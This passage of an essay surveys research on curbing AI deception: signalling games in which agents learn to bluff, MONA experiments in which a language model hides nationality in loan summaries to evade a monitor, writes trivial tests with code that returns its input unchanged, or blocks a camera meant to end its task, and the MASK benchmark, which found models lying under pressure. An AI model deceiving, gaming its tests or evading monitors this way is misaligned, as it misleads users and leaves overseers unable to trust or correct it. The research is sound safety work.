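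Farquhar and colleagues therefore add the condition that the delicate part must be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They think this may be reasonable for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences, but they admit that stability is hard to prove. The recommender in their experiment fails the condition.

### Deception in two small games

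Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, applied this method to lying. They use a definition that Ward and others had proposed earlier, under which one agent deceives another about a claim if:

- it intentionally causes the other agent's decision,
- the other agent falsely believes the claim, and
- it doesn't believe the claim itself.

An observer can also test for beliefs through behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the claim to be false.

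In the first game, a signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only this choice decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, and another point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller, so it attacks whenever it sees a retreat.

The signaller is strong 90% of the time. An honest signaller gets 3 points when it is strong and 1 when it is weak, an average of 2.8. One that always defends, bluffing when it is weak, gets 3 and 2, an average of 2.9. Bluffing adds only 0.1 points on average, but an agent trained in the ordinary way still learns to do it.

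The bluffing signaller acts the same whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength. The definition still counts the bluff as deception, because it requires only that the signaller not believe the claim. Kneer's second element is stricter, since it requires the signaller to know that the claim is false. The definition therefore covers an agent that has learned to make a useful claim whether or not it is true. That description may fit a model-free agent better than the word "lie" does.

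With a path-specific objective, the signaller trains as if its choice had no influence on the opponent. Its choice can then earn only the point for suitable behaviour, so it learns to be honest and scores 0.1 points less per game.

The second game shows the drawback of training that removes the signaller's influence on the other player. The signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal, and the other player bets on the number. The signaller normally scores when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would score more from a particular wrong bet. It can earn points only by influencing the other player, so without that influence every signal is equally good and it learns nothing. This training objective therefore prevents teaching, persuading and coordinating as well as lying.

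Sahbane and colleagues therefore tried a shield that checks whole policies instead of single actions. The program starts from a policy known to be honest and looks for better ones. It tests each new policy against the definition of deception in every possible situation and accepts it only if it passes. This method found the best honest policy in both games.

The program can recognise deception because it has a complete model of the game, including the other player's behaviour. Sahbane and colleagues concede that their games last a single turn, that the other player's policy is fixed, and that checking every situation may be impossible in larger problems. Their results show that a program can enforce a precise definition of deception when it has all the relevant information, but the developers of a customer service agent don't have a list of everything a customer might believe.

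### Approval for one step at a time

Many lies bring a reward only later. The robot sends its false message now and drives through the empty aisle several moves afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the message with that reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that doesn't credit actions with later rewards.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

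r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Future rewards don't count, as with a discount factor of 0. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not learn how the world works, as Richens and colleagues showed, but here the overseer provides the foresight. The idea resembles Christiano's approval-directed agent.

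Under this method, the robot gains nothing from its false message when it later finds the aisle empty. It will learn to send the message only if the overseer approves. Byrd's trading agent would likewise have no reason to place fake bids unless its overseer approved of them, because the bids incur a fee and earn nothing until the later sale.

In the experiment closest to a rule about purpose, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was supposed to decide on loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave out the nationality, and a monitor penalised any hint of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the correct answer agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and with nationality every time. A right answer earned 1 and a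 wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored well above 0.4 and received almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. One Welsh teacher earned $355 a year more than she spent, and the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary described her as having very little disposable income. Either description would be unobjectionable by itself. The fault lay in the model's reason for choosing between them, which the monitor couldn't detect.

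Changing the nationality in the applications while keeping the correct answers the same exposed the trick, because the ordinary model's score fell sharply. A model trained with MONA, using the same rewards and the same monitor, scored about 0.4 whether or not the nationality was changed. Training gave it no incentive to put a code in its summaries, because the reward for the final decision didn't affect how it learned to write them.

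The monitor had little to do with this result. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the outcome was much the same. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

Two other experiments had similar results. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. After ordinary training, it wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote more varied tests and code that actually sorted the list. In the second experiment, an agent on a small grid could earn extra reward by pushing a box in front of a camera that was supposed to end the task. The agent learned to block the camera under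 ordinary training but not under MONA. MONA also corrected an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time.

### Lies that fit into one step

MONA removes the incentive for schemes that need several steps, but not for a lie that earns approval immediately. If the overseer believes the robot's message about the fallen shelf, they may reward it as a helpful warning. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear, and prove that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive.

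The MONA paper replies that harmful single steps are often easier to detect than schemes spread over many, and that designers should make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. It also recommends combining MONA with methods that help people evaluate difficult answers. The paper itself describes this argument as a practical one, and a false statement can be very short and still hard to check.

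The source of the approval also matters. When the researchers had a separate, unchanging copy of the model make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval for each summary, the hidden code came back. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action looks useful without seeing how it turns out. Even a forecast can reveal the outcome. If the overseer relied on a prediction market, traders who noticed the code might correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why they predicted it.

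Another objection is that an agent limited to what its overseer understands will miss good ideas. Farquhar and colleagues agree that an agent trained with MONA would probably never have found AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. But they prove that if the approval correctly reflects how an expert would carry on after each action, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert. They also advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems were too weak, and the stakes of their work too low, to make it worthwhile. That judgement looks less sound since the breach of Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026.

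Their experiments are also relevant to detectors like Byrd's. Farquhar and colleagues compare training an agent against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. An agent may learn to get past the monitor if doing so gets it more reward, as the loan model did.

### Telling a language model not to lie

A developer can write "do not lie" in a language model's instructions. The model was trained on a great deal of text about lying and can usually explain the difference between a lie and a mistake. This largely removes Ashton and Franklin's worry that the rule is hard to communicate, but it does not ensure that the model will obey the rule.

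Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure how honest models are under pressure. They argue that many earlier tests of honesty measured accuracy instead. Suppose the warehouse model believes that a crate is in aisle 3, but the crate is in aisle 4. The model is honest but wrong if it says "aisle 3", and dishonest but accurate if it says "aisle 4" to mislead someone.

The benchmark therefore compares a model's statements under pressure with the beliefs it states when nothing is pushing it to lie. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), it has more than 1,500 test cases, which apply six kinds of pressure. Some cases encourage the model to misstate well-known facts. Others give it private information and instructions that encourage it to tell the user a different story. The rest give it a chance to stand by an earlier falsehood,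 make up statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

Ren and colleagues found that most leading models did well on existing tests of truthfulness but often lied under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This suggests that knowing what is true, and presumably what a lie is, doesn't by itself make a model follow a rule against lying. Developers have replaced these models since the results came out in March 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often today's models lie.

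Asking a newer model whether it would lie isn't a good substitute for testing it, given how poorly Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted their own behaviour.

MASK tests Kneer's first two elements fairly directly, by looking for statements that contradict the model's beliefs, but it tests the third less clearly. Someone who asks a model to write disinformation knows the text is false, so the model isn't deceiving that person. It may be helping them deceive others, which is a different wrong and needs a different rule. A true but misleading statement, such as the one about this morning's fallen shelf, doesn't contradict the model's beliefs, so it would pass.

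An honest model can also be less useful to whoever gives it instructions. If a company tells its model to assure customers that their records are safe, and the model has information showing that the compactor has crushed them, it can't follow both that instruction and the rule against lying, so developers have to decide which takes priority.

Developers can also change a model's internal activations to strengthen a trait such as honesty. Ren and colleagues report that this method, called representation engineering, can improve honesty. It doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, but developers still have to find activations that correspond to honesty and not merely to sounding honest.

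The 2025 survey *AI Deception* concludes, more pessimistically, that sufficiently capable systems with enough incentive "inevitably" deceive when conditions trigger it. The experiments with MONA and path-specific objectives give some reason to doubt "inevitably", since changing the incentive changed the behaviour.

A developer might try to do the same for honesty by turning the MASK comparison into a reward, with a penalty whenever a model's statement contradicts the belief it reported earlier. This reward would depend on something like the agent's own knowledge. But a model that has falsely told a customer the records are safe could avoid the penalty either by starting to tell customers the truth or by giving the same false answer when the developer asks what it believes. To penalise the second behaviour, the developer would need to find out independently what had happened to the records.
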